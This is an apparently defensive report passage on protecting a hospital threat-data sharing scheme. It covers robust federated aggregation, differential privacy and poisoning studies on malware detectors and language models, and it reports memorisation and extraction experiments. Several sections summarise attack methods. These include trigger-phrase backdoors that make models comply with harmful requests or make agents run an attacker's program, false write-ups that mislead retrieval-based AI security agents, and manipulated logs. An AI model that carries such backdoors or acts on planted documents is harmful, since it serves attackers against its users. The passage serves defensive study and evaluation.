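Language models fine-tuned on incident reports can retain whole passages as well as labels. Segal, Elovici and Shabtai (2026), in *Provably Protecting Fine-Tuned LLMs from Training Data Extraction while Preserving Utility*, write that no practical defence had offered meaningful guarantees against extraction from fine-tuned models. Their method blends two models so that the result stays close to both, and keeps only the changes from fine-tuning that matter most. If one model never saw a secret, the blend should reproduce it only slightly more readily than that model would. The proof rests on assumptions that held in their tests, where the method caused no visible loss of quality. The hospitals could train each model on five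 members' reports, but an incident in both halves would lose this protection.

According to *SoK* (2023), a review of research on memorisation, models memorise rare examples whether they are useful or mislabelled, and the two kinds look alike during training. A dishonest hospital could exploit this by submitting a false label for an attack that nobody else has seen.

### Tolerating dishonest participants

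In federated learning, each hospital sends the server an update, which is a long list of numbers that describes how to change the model, and the server usually averages the updates. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* that no weighted average tolerates even one dishonest participant, because a participant who knows the other updates can force the average to any value.

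Their alternative, Krum, chooses an update that has many others close to it. With n participants, of whom at most f are dishonest, Krum adds up the squared distances from each update to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbors, and the server adopts the update with the smallest total. A dishonest update can still be chosen, but only if it lies near honest ones, which limits the damage. The proof requires n ≥ 2f + 3, so ten hospitals can tolerate three dishonest members but would need an eleventh hospital to tolerate four.

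The proof also assumes that honest updates are independent and similar. With ten participants, three of them dishonest, the typical distance between an honest update and the correct one must be less than about a ninth of the correct update's length. Updates from a children's hospital and a large university hospital may differ by far more. Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues (2025), in *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning*, a survey of more than 200 papers, warn that differences between participants' data weaken both robust combination and differential privacy.

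Later proofs use a weaker guarantee, which limits the error to a multiple of the natural spread among honest updates. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) shows that a slightly adapted Krum meets this guarantee with any dishonest minority, which means up to four hospitals out of ten. *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) shows that every robust rule has a worst-case error of at least f/(n − 2f). It also gives the first guarantee for MultiKrum, which averages several of the updates with the lowest totals and which practitioners often prefer. The table applies the paper's formulas to ten hospitals and gives the squared distance between the combined update and the honest hospitals' average, divided by the variance of the honest updates.

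| Dishonest hospitals out of ten | Lowest worst-case error of any rule | Most that MultiKrum's guarantee allows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.13 | 2.6 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 4.4 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 7.8 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 17.3 |
| 5 | No rule works | None |

These limits are on the number of dishonest participants, and one intruder may control several. If four hospitals use the same IT supplier, an intruder at the supplier could turn all four into dishonest participants at once.

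Robust rules may also discard information from honest participants. If only one hospital has seen a new attack, its update may differ from the others, and Krum treats that difference as a warning sign. Only trials can show how often this happens with real security data.

### Hidden updates

Krum requires the server to compare individual updates, which exposes the contributors. Researchers have used such updates to reconstruct training data and to infer whether particular records were in it. Secure aggregation prevents this with a cryptographic protocol that shows the server only the sum of the updates. But the server can then only average the updates, and one dishonest hospital can control the average.

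Some researchers respond with zero-knowledge proofs, which let a contributor show that a hidden update obeys a rule without revealing the update. Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues survey this approach and a related system called RoFL. A natural rule is to cap each update's length at some value C. Swapping one honest update for a dishonest one then moves the average of ten hospitals' updates by at most C/5. The cap does not reveal whether an update of permitted length came from false labels.

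The operator could instead hide updates only within small groups and compare the groups' sums. With five pairs of hospitals, one dishonest hospital corrupts its pair's sum, so the scheme could tolerate at most two dishonest hospitals, compared with four if the server saw every update.

Secure aggregation protects little in very small schemes. With two participants, each can subtract its own update from the sum and obtain the other's. The finished model can also leak data. In 2023 the Swedish data protection authority examined a project in which two healthcare providers trained a model together. It could not rule out that either provider would gain access to the other's personal data by using its own records to attack the joint model. The authority said this conclusion did not apply to every form of federated learning.

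Hidden updates combine well with differential privacy. As *DP-Hype* (2025) explains, each of n contributors can add noise with variance σ²/n, so the sum carries the full variance σ² and no one has to trust the server. If three of the ten hospitals secretly left out their noise, 70% of the variance would remain, and by the standard formula the effective ε would rise by about a fifth, from 0.5 to 0.6.

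### A limit on poisoning

Differential privacy limits how much dishonest contributors can influence a model as well as what curious observers can learn, because its bound covers any training outcome, including a detector that misses a particular ransomware. Suppose honest training would produce such a detector 1% of the time, δ is negligible, and the operator protects each hospital at ε = 0.5. One dishonest hospital joining the scheme can raise that probability to at most 1.65%, and three can raise it to at most 4.5%.

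The limit depends on the version of differential privacy. Sørensen, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Bounds on the Posterior-to-Prior Ratios for Inclusion Belief under Bounded Differential Privacy*, distinguish a version in which the two datasets differ by one added or removed record from one in which they differ by one replaced record. An existing member that swaps its true records for false ones has both removed and added data, so under the add-or-remove version the change counts twice and the limit for one hospital rises to 2.7%.

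If the operator protects single records instead, the limit soon becomes useless as the number of planted records grows. At ε = 0.5 per record, ten planted records could raise the probability from 1% to as much as 99%.

The protection is only relative to the detector that noisy training would have produced without the poison, and the noise may make that detector worse. It also depends on a cap on each hospital's influence, which a server that receives only the sum of the updates cannot impose alone. The proofs attached to hidden updates therefore matter for privacy as well as for protection against poisoning.

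### What no theorem covers

In the proofs about dishonest participants, an honest participant is one that follows the procedure, whether or not its labels are right. Bareilles and colleagues note that when a majority of participants agree, "any reasonable aggregation rule should output the common value". Suppose that eight of the ten hospitals label their files with the same antivirus product, and the product misses a ransomware family. A robust rule would preserve the mistake and might discard the updates from the two hospitals that labeled it correctly. Differential privacy would not help either, because at ε = 0.5 per hospital, eight hospitals together could still teach the model almost anything.

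The theorems also don't cover misuse of a model that works as intended. Attackers can test malware against a private, unpoisoned classifier as easily as against any other, and a language model that explains an intrusion to hospital staff can also explain it to an intruder.

Training with a small ε also does not protect the stored data. *Information Flows for Athletes' Health and Performance Data* (2024) describes NIST's pyramid of conditions for privacy, which has ε and the unit of privacy at the top and basic data security at the bottom. Each level depends on those below it. Federated learning removes the central pool, but each hospital's own logs remain as exposed as before. If the scheme keeps a central pool, an outsider who copies it gets every hospital's reports in full, even if the operator trained the detector at ε = 0.1.

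## Experiments on poisoned security data

Few operators meet the theorems' conditions when training, so the ten hospitals also need to know how an ordinary detector behaves when someone has planted false records in its pool. Researchers test this by corrupting part of a dataset, training a model on it and counting how often the model makes the mistake the attacker wanted. In a central pool, an attacker can influence the model only through the data, whereas a dishonest participant in federated learning can also tamper with the updates it sends.

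### Backdoors in malware detectors

Security companies train malware detectors partly on files that strangers submit to VirusTotal, labeled by its antivirus engines. Severi, Meyer and colleagues (2020), in *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers*, studied an attacker who exploits this without controlling the labels. The attacker submits harmless files that share a chosen pattern, and the engines correctly label them harmless. A detector trained on enough of these files learns to treat the pattern as a sign of safety, so it misses malware that carries the pattern.

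The main dataset had 600,000 Windows files, half of them malicious. Of two smaller ones, one held 10,000 PDF documents and the other about 129,000 Android apps. The researchers counted only malware that an unpoisoned detector caught, so every figure in the last column would be 100% without the attack.

| What the attacker knows and can change | Files | Dose | Malware with the pattern that the detector still caught |
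|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the detector and its data; few limits on changes | Windows | 1% | Under 3% |
| Can only query the detector; files must keep working | Windows | 1% | 44.6% |
| Has a fifth of the data and a substitute detector; files must keep working | Windows | 1% | About 89% |
| The same attacker with a larger dose | Windows | 4% | About 60% |
| Files must keep working | PDF | 1.5% | 21.1% |
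| Has a substitute detector; files must keep working | Android | 2% | 42.9% |

The first row is a worst case, and the attack weakens quickly when the attacker knows less. Even so, the weakest attacker hid about 40% of malicious files by poisoning 4% of the training files, or 24,000 files. The alterations also disabled some of the malware, and only 61% to 66% of the altered files still did harm. Accuracy on ordinary files barely changed in the Windows and Android tests, so a routine accuracy check would not have revealed the backdoor.

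In *Being Single Has Benefits*, Shapira, Rosenberg and colleagues (2020) tried to hide one malicious file while the detector kept catching related malware. On the same kind of Windows data, detection of the chosen file fell from about 99% to zero when poisoned files made up just under 4% of the training set in the attacker's best case and 7.5% on average. They estimate that an attacker who uploaded the files directly would need a few million. That is plausible, since Severi and colleagues put commercial training sets at tens to hundreds of millions of files, and 7.5% of 40 million is three million. The paper's other method avoids mass uploads but requires tampering with software that many products share, which is itself a serious attack.

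Two years later, *Jigsaw Puzzle* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) tested an attack that hides only one malware family, on the reasoning that malware authors have no incentive to protect their competitors' work. The experiments used 149,534 Android apps and poisoned a much smaller share of the training set, 0.1% or about 100 apps. Across ten families, 74% to 98% of the attacker's malware escaped detection. The attack also unintentionally hid 9% to 66% of other malware, depending on the family. These results assume the attacker had all the training data. With a tenth of it, the success rate across three families ranged from 49% to 95%.

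The hospitals should probably worry most about this kind of attacker, because a ransomware group would want to hide only its own tools. Having old samples of the group's malware would not be enough protection. The attack succeeded more than 88% of the time on each of the three malware families tested, even when the defender's training set included about two thirds of the family's genuine samples, correctly labelled.

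The 2020 attack, however, was easier to detect than it first seemed. Yang and Chen's team trained thousands of small models, half of them poisoned, and then trained another model to tell the two groups apart. Given one clean detector and one poisoned at a 4% rate with the stealthiest 2020 method, this test would rank them correctly about 92% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The same test mostly missed the 2022 attack, so a clean result is weak evidence that a detector is safe.

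### Attacks on the labels

The early attackers needed to know which measurements of a file the detector used. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), a different group, removed that requirement in *Weaponizing Ground Truth*. Their attacker knows nothing about the detector, but submits altered files to antivirus scanning and sees the verdicts. Small alterations can change the antivirus verdicts while barely changing the measurements a machine-learning detector uses, so a detector trained on those verdicts learns the wrong label for similar files.

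The experiment used 13 antivirus engines, eight detectors of different designs and 60 target files, half of them malicious. With 100 planted files per target, the detectors misjudged 92% of the targets on average. The paper gives the share of planted files as 0.06% of the training set per target, but the files for all 60 targets made up 3.7%. With five planted files per target, or 0.22% of the training set in total, the detectors still misjudged 56%. The average F1 score, which reflects both missed malware and false alarms, fell by at most 0.15 percentage points.

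A smaller test on VirusTotal itself gave a more mixed result. After the researchers altered 30 harmless files, the average number of engines that flagged them rose from zero to 25.9. For 30 altered malicious files, the average fell from 52.4 to 29.4. EMBER2024 labels a file malicious if at least five engines flag it and harmless if none do, so it would typically mislabel the altered harmless files as malicious but still label the malicious ones correctly.

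A strict labelling rule makes it hard to pass malware off as harmless, because the attacker has to get it past every antivirus engine. The rule does much less to stop someone from making legitimate software look malicious. A detector that learned to block the software running a hospital's scanner or patient records system could do as much damage as a missed attack.

Dolejš, Jureček and Lórencz (2026), in *Gray-Box Poisoning of Continuous Malware Ingestion Pipelines*, studied malware detectors that companies retrain on a stream of new files. The attacker in their experiments has public data and a rough substitute for the detector, and wants the real detector to miss more malware in general. When disguised malware labeled "harmless" made up 2.85% of the training data, the share of malware the detector caught fell from 94.7% to 86.0%. Performance stayed stable when the same kind of files were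 labeled correctly.

The damage is probably smaller than the drop suggests. The detector's false alarms also fell, from 3.2% to 0.9%, and its ability to rank malicious files above harmless ones hardly changed. The poison most likely raised the score a file needed to be called malicious, and an operator with trusted data could lower that threshold again. The experiment used a subset of 12,500 files and a single round of poisoning, so it can't show how the damage would build up over months.

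### A fixed number of documents

All of these studies state the amount of poisoned data as a share of the total. If an attack's success depends on that share, a larger pool is safer, since an attacker needs more files to reach 1% of it. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this for language models in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The work came from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, with university partners.

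"Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples" describes 72 models trained from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Each model's training text included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, meant to make the model produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared and write normally otherwise. The backdoor did not work with 100 documents, but with 250 it worked at every model size, although the largest models read more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents were 0.0035% of the training text for a model with 600 million parameters and 0.00016% for one with 13 billion.

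The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, which is closer to what the hospitals would do. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo so that a trigger phrase made them comply with harmful requests they would otherwise refuse. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack. One likely reason is that clean examples never contain the trigger, so they do not teach the model to refuse when it appears.

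The table shows what would follow if the 250 figure held for a language model trained on incident reports, compared with a rule under which the attacker must poison 1% of the pool. The last column gives the number of randomly chosen reports that reviewers would have to read for a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 250, if they recognise every poisoned report they read.

| Reports in the pool | 250 reports as a share | Reports needed under a 1% rule | Reports to review |
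|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 25% | 10 | 11 |
| 10,000 | 2.5% | 100 | About 120 |
| 100,000 | 0.25% | 1,000 | About 1,200 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.025% | 10,000 | About 12,000 |

If an attack needs a fixed number of poisoned reports, reviewers' work grows in proportion to the pool while the attacker's stays the same. A small pool is fairly safe from outsiders, because 250 poisoned reports would be a quarter of everything the hospitals had collected. A pool with more members also gives attackers more ways in. If each hospital had a 2% chance per year of harbouring someone willing and able to poison the data, the yearly chance of at least one such hospital would be 18% among ten hospitals and 87% among a hundred.

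The finding also suggests a simple defence, which is to cap the number of training reports from each hospital. With a cap of 50, an attacker who needs 250 reports would have to control five hospitals. The cap doesn't depend on recognising bad reports. But it would discard genuine data from the hospitals that suffered the most attacks, and it would not stop an intruder at an IT supplier that several hospitals share.

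### How far the number carries over

The number of examples needed is not always 250. *Homeopathic Learning*, a November 2026 paper on fine-tuning, found that planting a different behaviour, answering a particular person in German, took at least about 500 examples, and 400 were too few. The minimum seemed to depend on the batch size, the number of examples a model processes in each training step.

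With 500 poisoned examples and 128 examples per training step, adding clean data weakened the planted behaviour once the dataset exceeded about 64,000 examples, because the average step then contained less than one poisoned example. The behaviour still appeared with 100,000 clean examples. With 1,500 poisoned examples, it reached a peak rate of between 42% and 62% at every size tested, up to 400,000 clean examples. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) reports that some dilution can even strengthen the effect. One model trained only on 15,000 poisoned examples never learned the behaviour.

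According to *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026), a model's sensitivity to poisoned data depends on how far training has progressed as well as on its size, so the timing of the measurement matters.

Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text slowly weakened one backdoor. They did not test whether a backdoor planted in the original training text survives the later training that turns a raw model into a usable assistant. Two 2026 studies addressed that question and reached different answers.

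In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested an attacker who controlled at most 0.1% of the pretraining text and knew nothing about the later training. The backdoor was designed to make an agent that operates a computer download and run the attacker's program. At the 0.1% dose, it survived later training on clean data in a model with 4 billion parameters, and worked on 92.7% of test prompts with one kind of trigger and 10.5% with another. Success rose with model size, and the more effective trigger worked on only 13.1% of test prompts in a model with 600 million parameters.

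These rates overstate how often a single try works, because Hu and colleagues counted a prompt as a success if any of 32 tries worked. A rate of 92.7% on that measure is compatible with as few as 8% of single tries succeeding. The dose was also large, at 100 million tokens (fragments of words), compared with 420,000 in the 250 documents. But the largest model still showed some effect at a dose of 0.0005%, or 500,000 tokens, which is close to the amount in the 250 documents.

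*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) reports a contrasting result. Poison planted in public discussions made models favour one named entity over another. After instruction tuning, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the effect, and models with 709 million and 1.3 billion kept less than 15%. The two results may not conflict, because a general preference shows up in ordinary answers, where later training can overwrite it, but a backdoor stays inactive during later training unless its trigger appears.

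The safest assumption for the hospitals is that a few hundred false reports could plant a simple behaviour in a fine-tuned model, and that a larger pool of reports would not reliably protect them. This evidence comes from language models. The malware studies mostly varied the amount of poisoned data within a dataset of one size, so they do not show whether a fixed number of poisoned samples is also enough for file classifiers as the dataset grows.

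### False reports fed to threat-intelligence tools

Some systems read public posts and reports, pick out those about security threats and pass them to analysts. Shafee, Bessani and Ferreira (2025), in *False Alarms, Real Damage*, tested an attack that posts machine-written text that sounds like a security warning but contains no real threat. They generated 11,074 such texts and asked three security professionals to discard any that did not resemble security content. The professionals discarded 1,340 (12%). A specialised classifier accepted 97% of the rest as genuine security news, or 85% of all the texts generated. When used as classifiers, ChatGPT-4o accepted 75% and ChatGPT-5-mini accepted 68%.

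The researchers then added 9,402 of the accepted texts to the classifier's training data over seven rounds of retraining, as would happen if analysts confirmed them. Its F1 score stayed above 0.90 until they had added 4,500 false texts. By the end it had fallen from 0.93 to 0.57, and the classifier missed about half of the genuine security texts. But by then nearly half of the texts labelled as security news were false. An attacker would have to keep this up through several retraining rounds without anyone noticing the decline.

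The human review in this study was also weaker than it sounds, because the professionals judged whether a text looked like security content, not whether its claims were true. Analysts who looked up the vulnerabilities described might have rejected far more texts.

One false document can immediately mislead a tool that looks up reports, because the tool needs no retraining to use new documents. Park, Choi and Nam (2026), in *Poisoned Playbooks*, placed one false write-up in a store of 8,651 and tested whether AI security agents acted on it. In their setup, the attacker can publish text but has no access to the agent. The researchers needed 30 to 60 minutes to write each false document.

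Whether the agent believed the document depended mostly on whether it could check the claim. It rejected the false account every time for three famous vulnerabilities that the model already knew well. It adopted the false account every time for seven recent ones, where the claim was about how software behaves while running and the agent had no local evidence. In an eighth recent case, an older model believed the claim, but Claude Opus 4.6 rejected it because it knew the software. Stronger models than those tested may therefore reject more false claims, but reasoning can't replace evidence the agent doesn't have.

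These rates were measured under conditions that favoured the attacker. In some tests the researchers gave the false document directly to the model, and in others they removed correct documents that would have competed with it. The hospitals' store could also lack competing documents, because when one hospital reports a new attack, its report may be the only one there. The same would be true of a false report about a new attack.

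Attackers can also mislead an AI analyst through the logs it reads, since they control some of the text in them. Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, measured an average success rate of 26.6% for this kind of manipulation, which happens when the model is used and does not affect its training.

### From experiments to a working pool

Most of the malware experiments used public collections, some of them old, such as Drebin, the source of the Android apps in the 2020 study. Severi and colleagues had to assume that the attacker knows which measurements the detector uses. This assumption is realistic for a public design such as EMBER but less so for a company's private one. However, the 2026 attack on antivirus labels suggests that secrecy offers limited protection.

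Experimenters usually place the poisoned files directly in the training set, but a real attacker has to get them selected. EMBER2024 took only a sample of the files on VirusTotal, so an attacker would have to submit many more files than the number planted in the experiments. If an operator keeps one submitted file in 50, getting 100 into the training set takes about 5,000 submissions. EMBER2024 also discarded near-duplicates. The planted files in Yang and colleagues' 2026 experiment included many slight variants of each target, so removing near-duplicates might well have weakened the attack, but it was not among the six defences they tried.

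Other assumptions favour the attacker even more. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (2026) considers a company whose staff inspect the most unusual new files before retraining. Its experiments assume that every file added at retraining came from the attacker, in order to isolate the effect of the poison. *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation* (2025) studies language models that handle security alerts and acknowledges using a simplified, synthetic set of alerts.

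Other simplifications make the experiments understate the risk. Researchers test a few attacks within a limited budget, while a patient attacker can adapt to the defence. Contributors to a closed scheme may also face less scrutiny than strangers who upload files to a public service. In the hospital scheme, members supply their own labels, so a malicious member doesn't have to fool any antivirus engine.

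The experiments are therefore good evidence that the danger exists, but they don't reliably show how often an attack would succeed in practice. They do firmly support the conclusion that a detector can score almost perfectly when tested on ordinary data and still carry a backdoor.

### Filtering

The simplest defence is to remove suspicious records before training. Severi and colleagues tried three filters on 6,000 poisoned Windows files. Against the cruder attacks, the best filter removed all 6,000, but also removed 11,000 to 15,000 harmless files out of 300,000. Against the stealthiest attack, it removed about 200 poisoned files. The filter worked only when the researchers limited the data to the measurements that mattered most to the detector, on the assumption that the attacker would target them.

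In the 2026 antivirus experiment, the six defences also had little effect, lowering the attack's success rate from 92% to between 82% and 87%. Five removed the most suspicious 5% of files in each class, and the sixth trained several models on separate parts of the data and combined their votes.

Dolejš and colleagues admitted a new file only if three models, each looking at a different aspect of it, agreed. This filter caught 95.6% of the most heavily altered files and kept 84.5% of the clean data. But the heavily altered files had done much less damage than the lightly altered ones, lowering detection by less than two points even when they made up 6.7% of the training data.

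When poison is rare, a filter can remove far more clean files than poisoned ones. In a pool of one million files with 10,000 poisoned ones, a filter with these rates would remove about 9,560 poisoned files and 153,000 clean ones. An operator could send the rejected files to analysts instead of deleting them, but 94% of those files would be clean. The clean files that a filter rejects are also likely to be unusual, and the hospitals hoped to learn about unusual attacks from each other.

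### Trusted data

An operator can keep a set of records whose origin and labels it has checked, and use them to test each new version of the model. This would reveal a general decline like the one in the threat-intelligence experiment and let the operator correct a shifted threshold. The test is much less useful against a backdoor, because the trusted records don't contain the attacker's pattern.

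Testing a retrained detector on a few samples from every malware family works somewhat better. Shapira and colleagues found that this check detected attacks that hid a whole family, with about 99% accuracy, but failed against attacks that hid a single file. It would also miss a backdoor that activates only when malware carries an extra pattern.

Trusted data are most useful against attempts to make legitimate software look malicious. A hospital knows which programs it runs, so it can scan them all with each new version of the detector before installing it, but it does not know which malware it will meet next year.

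Clean data can also repair a poisoned model. *PBP* (2024) proposes fine-tuning a poisoned malware classifier on a small clean set to remove the backdoor without knowing its trigger. This requires data that the attacker has never touched, which a sharing scheme may lack if all its records come from members. The hospitals would have to build the clean set themselves, for instance from incidents that an outside investigator has confirmed.

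### Provenance and independent checks

When an operator can't tell a false report from a true one, they can check where it came from. *AuthRank* (Jia, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) scores each document in a store by how much other documents support it and by its authors' record, much as search engines rank web pages by their links. The model then gives more weight to high-scoring documents. On a standard set of general questions, with one to five false documents planted for each, this raised accuracy by about 10 to 15%.

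The test on threat intelligence had only five questions, all about known hacking groups. The system answered four correctly. For the fifth, the search returned only false documents, and the system sensibly gave no answer. Jia and colleagues assume that the attacker doesn't know about the scoring. An attacker who did could plant documents that support one another.

Asking the model to check claims takes fewer resources. Park and colleagues instructed their agents to separate claims they could verify from those they could not. On five test challenges, the share of cases in which the agent followed the false document fell from 100% to roughly zero. The agents could check claims against source code or other local evidence, and the instruction would help less without it. Retrieving several documents also reduced the error rate substantially, provided a correct one existed. For manipulated logs,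 the strongest defence Pandey and Bhujang tried cut the attacker's average success rate to 11.8%.

Provenance would be most valuable when only one hospital has reported a new attack, but that report would score poorly because no other documents support it. The operator could rely instead on the hospital's record of accurate reports, unless an intruder is writing under its name. A practical compromise is to mark the report as unconfirmed and let a person decide whether to act on it.

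All of this requires the operator to know who sent each entry. Automated Indicator Sharing removes the contributor's identity before distributing entries, so recipients cannot score contributors or limit how much each one supplies to a model. CISA could do both before removing the names, and so could the hospitals' operator.

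## Experiments on what models memorise and give away

To trace poisoned entries to their source, the operator has to record who sent each one, and that record also shows which hospitals were attacked. The operator can keep the record out of the training data, but the reports may name the victim, its staff and its machines, and a model trained on them may repeat those details to anyone who uses it. Researchers measure this risk by training a model on records that contain known secrets and counting how many an attacker can extract.

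### How researchers measure leaks

In an extraction test, the attacker has part of a training record, such as the text before a phone number, and succeeds if the model supplies the missing part exactly. An outsider who has never seen any of a hospital's report would probably recover less. But researchers usually make only a few attempts per secret, and a patient attacker could make many more.

In a membership test, the attacker already has the whole record and wants to know whether it was in the training set. *Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (2016) defined the test for attackers who can only send inputs to the model and see its outputs. Attackers give each record a score, usually based on how well the model predicts it, and treat the records with high scores as members. Researchers often summarise the result as an AUC, the probability that a random member scores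 higher than a random non-member. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1.

The AUC is a poor guide to false alarms. Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction*, used membership scores to separate a language model's correct guesses at its training text from its incorrect ones. About half of the guesses were correct. With the best score, they accepted 41% of the correct guesses and 5% of the incorrect ones, so about 89% of the accepted guesses were correct. The same rates would be much less useful to an attacker against the hospital scheme. If the attacker held records of incidents at 200 hospitals, ten of them members, the test would flag about four members and nine or ten non-members, so only 30% of the flagged hospitals would be members.

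A memorisation score also needs a reference for comparison, and the choice of reference determines what counts as memorisation. Many incident reports mention that intruders sent a deceptive email, so a model fine-tuned on such reports will predict that sentence well without having memorised any one report. Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *TRAP* that most memorisation scores measure whether the model gives a piece of text more probability than a reference would.

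| Reference | What counts as memorisation | In the hospital scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | Everything the model has learned | Ordinary English grammar |
| A general language model | Everything learned from the specialised data | Phrases common to most incident reports |
| A model trained the same way on the other half of the records | Only what the other half does not support | One hospital's name or network address |

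Ustaomeroglu and colleagues use the last of these. They score each token as log p(token) − log p_ref(token), where p and p_ref are the probabilities that the fine-tuned and reference models give the token after the same preceding text. If the fine-tuned model gives a hospital's name a probability of 20% and the reference gives it 0.1%, the score is log 200, or about 5.3. The expected score, averaged over all the training text, equals the difference between the model's error on new records and its error on training records.

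Attackers rarely have a second model trained on similar records, but they often have the public model that the operator started from. Segal and colleagues cite a test that used the public starting model as the reference and reached an AUC of about 0.77. The target models were fine-tuned with LoRA, a low-compute method that trains a small add-on and leaves the original parameters unchanged.

### Extraction results before 2025

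The early results came mostly from models trained on internet text. As Al Sahili and colleagues recount, Carlini and co-authors recovered training text, some of it sensitive, from GPT-2 in 2021. They later showed that memorisation increases with model size, how often a passage appears in the training data and how much preceding text the attacker supplies. Nasr and co-authors then extracted gigabytes of training data from a range of language models, and some from ChatGPT. Membership tests, which try to tell whether a given text was in the training data, did much worse on such models. Duan and co-authors found that most performed close to random guessing. Meeus and co-authors traced some apparently strong results to flawed benchmarks, in which a simple classifier could identify the training texts by their vocabulary without using the model.

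Al Sahili and colleagues repeated the extraction test on passages that each appeared once in the training text. A model with 125 million parameters completed 20% of them exactly, one with 1.3 billion completed 51%, and one with 6 billion completed 71%. The passages came from a benchmark whose makers chose text that was fairly easy to extract, so the rates for ordinary text would be lower.

### What a match proves

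Researchers disagree about how much text a model must reproduce to show that it memorised the source. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, a 2026 paper, describes fine-tuning three leading models on one novelist's books and then testing them on other copyrighted books. By the paper's measure, the models reproduced as much as 85% to 90% of a book.

Cooper (2026) calls that measurement invalid in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*. The measurement counted every run of at least five matching words, pooled over 100 attempts at each passage, while the usual standard is 50 tokens, or about 37 words. Each prompt also contained a detailed summary of the passage, from which a capable model might rebuild short phrases. Cooper adds that nobody ran the same test on books published after the models' training, which would have shown how high a score can be by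 chance.

As precautions, the researchers whom Cooper criticises discounted five-word runs that also appeared in the prompt and repeated the test with models fine-tuned on invented stories, which scored lower. Cooper replies that one of those models still scored 19.4% on *The Handmaid's Tale*, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's description of "near-zero extraction". But Cooper accepts the longest matches, which ran to about 460 words, as genuine, and agrees that fine-tuning can bring out text that a model memorised earlier. Cooper is not a neutral party, having co-written several studies that use the longer standard.

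Neither standard suits security data well. If a model reproduced 37 consecutive words of an incident report, that would be strong evidence of memorisation, but leaking a hospital's name does harm and takes only two or three words. For short secrets, the best safeguard against coincidence is to run the same test on a model that never saw the record. A random ten-digit number is very unlikely to appear by luck, but an email address can often be guessed from its owner's name. In *Sleeping Secrets*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that a model produced 13 of 100 people's email addresses without having seen any of them.

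### One incident, many reports

Fine-tuning is closest to what the hospitals would do, because it uses a small, specialised dataset that may be full of confidential details. Al Sahili and colleagues used LoRA to fine-tune two small models on emails from Enron, an American energy company whose internal mail became public after it collapsed. The data included 14,500 general emails and 2,000 emails with a phone number, each appearing one to five times. The attacker had the text before the number and could query the model, but did not have its parameters or the training data.

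| Share of numbers recovered when the email appeared | Once | Twice | Three times | Four times | Five times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 33.5% | 37.6% | 68.0% | 65.2% | 73.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 44.8% | 60.8% | 87.6% | 90.0% | 94.4% |

The attacker could also tell which guesses to trust, because each model's confidence separated correct numbers from incorrect ones with an AUC of about 0.91.

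These rates may overstate how much models would leak from private data. The Enron emails have been public for years, so the models may already have been trained on some of them, and a sender's phone number can recur in the signature of many emails. Still, extracting a third or more of the numbers that appeared only once is surprising. Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues (2026), in *On the Privacy of LLMs*, also found that extraction increased with repetition, in models whose original training text included Enron's email addresses and phone numbers.

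Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, controlled repetition more carefully. They planted 800 email addresses and phone numbers among 75,000 other training examples, with each secret appearing 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 or 50 times. Some of those other examples taught the models to pick out personal information from a passage, much as a security assistant might pick out network addresses from a report.

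| Model | Secrets recovered after 5 appearances | Fewest appearances at which the attack recovered half |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.4% | 10 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 46.9% | 10 |
| Gemma-3-1B | Near zero | 50 |
| VaultGemma-1B | Near zero | More than 50 |

Different secrets appeared at each level, so Noor and colleagues also tested Gemma-2 with the same 50 secrets repeated an increasing number of times. The attack recovered none of them after one appearance, 36% after five and 90% after ten.

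Both studies include Llama-3.2-1B, but the recovery rate after five appearances was 73.6% in one and 16.4% in the other. The second study used more of other training data, which probably explains part of the difference, and earlier exposure to the Enron emails may explain some of the rest. Operators therefore can't rely on either study for a safe number of repetitions.

Security data are highly repetitive. One ransomware attack on a hospital might produce a first alert, several updates, an investigator's report and a summary for the whole sector, and the name of a compromised account could appear thousands of times in the logs. Distribution adds more copies, so training on both of the main Automated Indicator Sharing collections would probably include many entries twice.

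Noor and colleagues repeated each secret in identical surrounding text, whereas different people would describe the same attack in different words. Varied wording might weaken the effect of repetition but is unlikely to remove it. Makhlouf and colleagues still saw the effect when they counted every occurrence of an address or phone number in the training data, not only identical passages.

### Rare records and long training

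How long the operator trains a model also affects how much it memorises. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues fine-tuned models of many sizes on student essays with real personal details, invented job applications, and clinical case reports with invented patient identifiers added. Operators usually stop training when the model's error on held-out records stops falling. Memorisation kept rising after that point, until training had lasted about ten times as long, and then levelled off. Stopping at the usual point avoided much of the memorisation, but not all.

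Models memorised more of each record when they were trained on fewer records. They also memorised more when each training step changed their parameters more, even if they fitted the training data equally well in the end. These results favour training on a large pool of data with small parameter updates.

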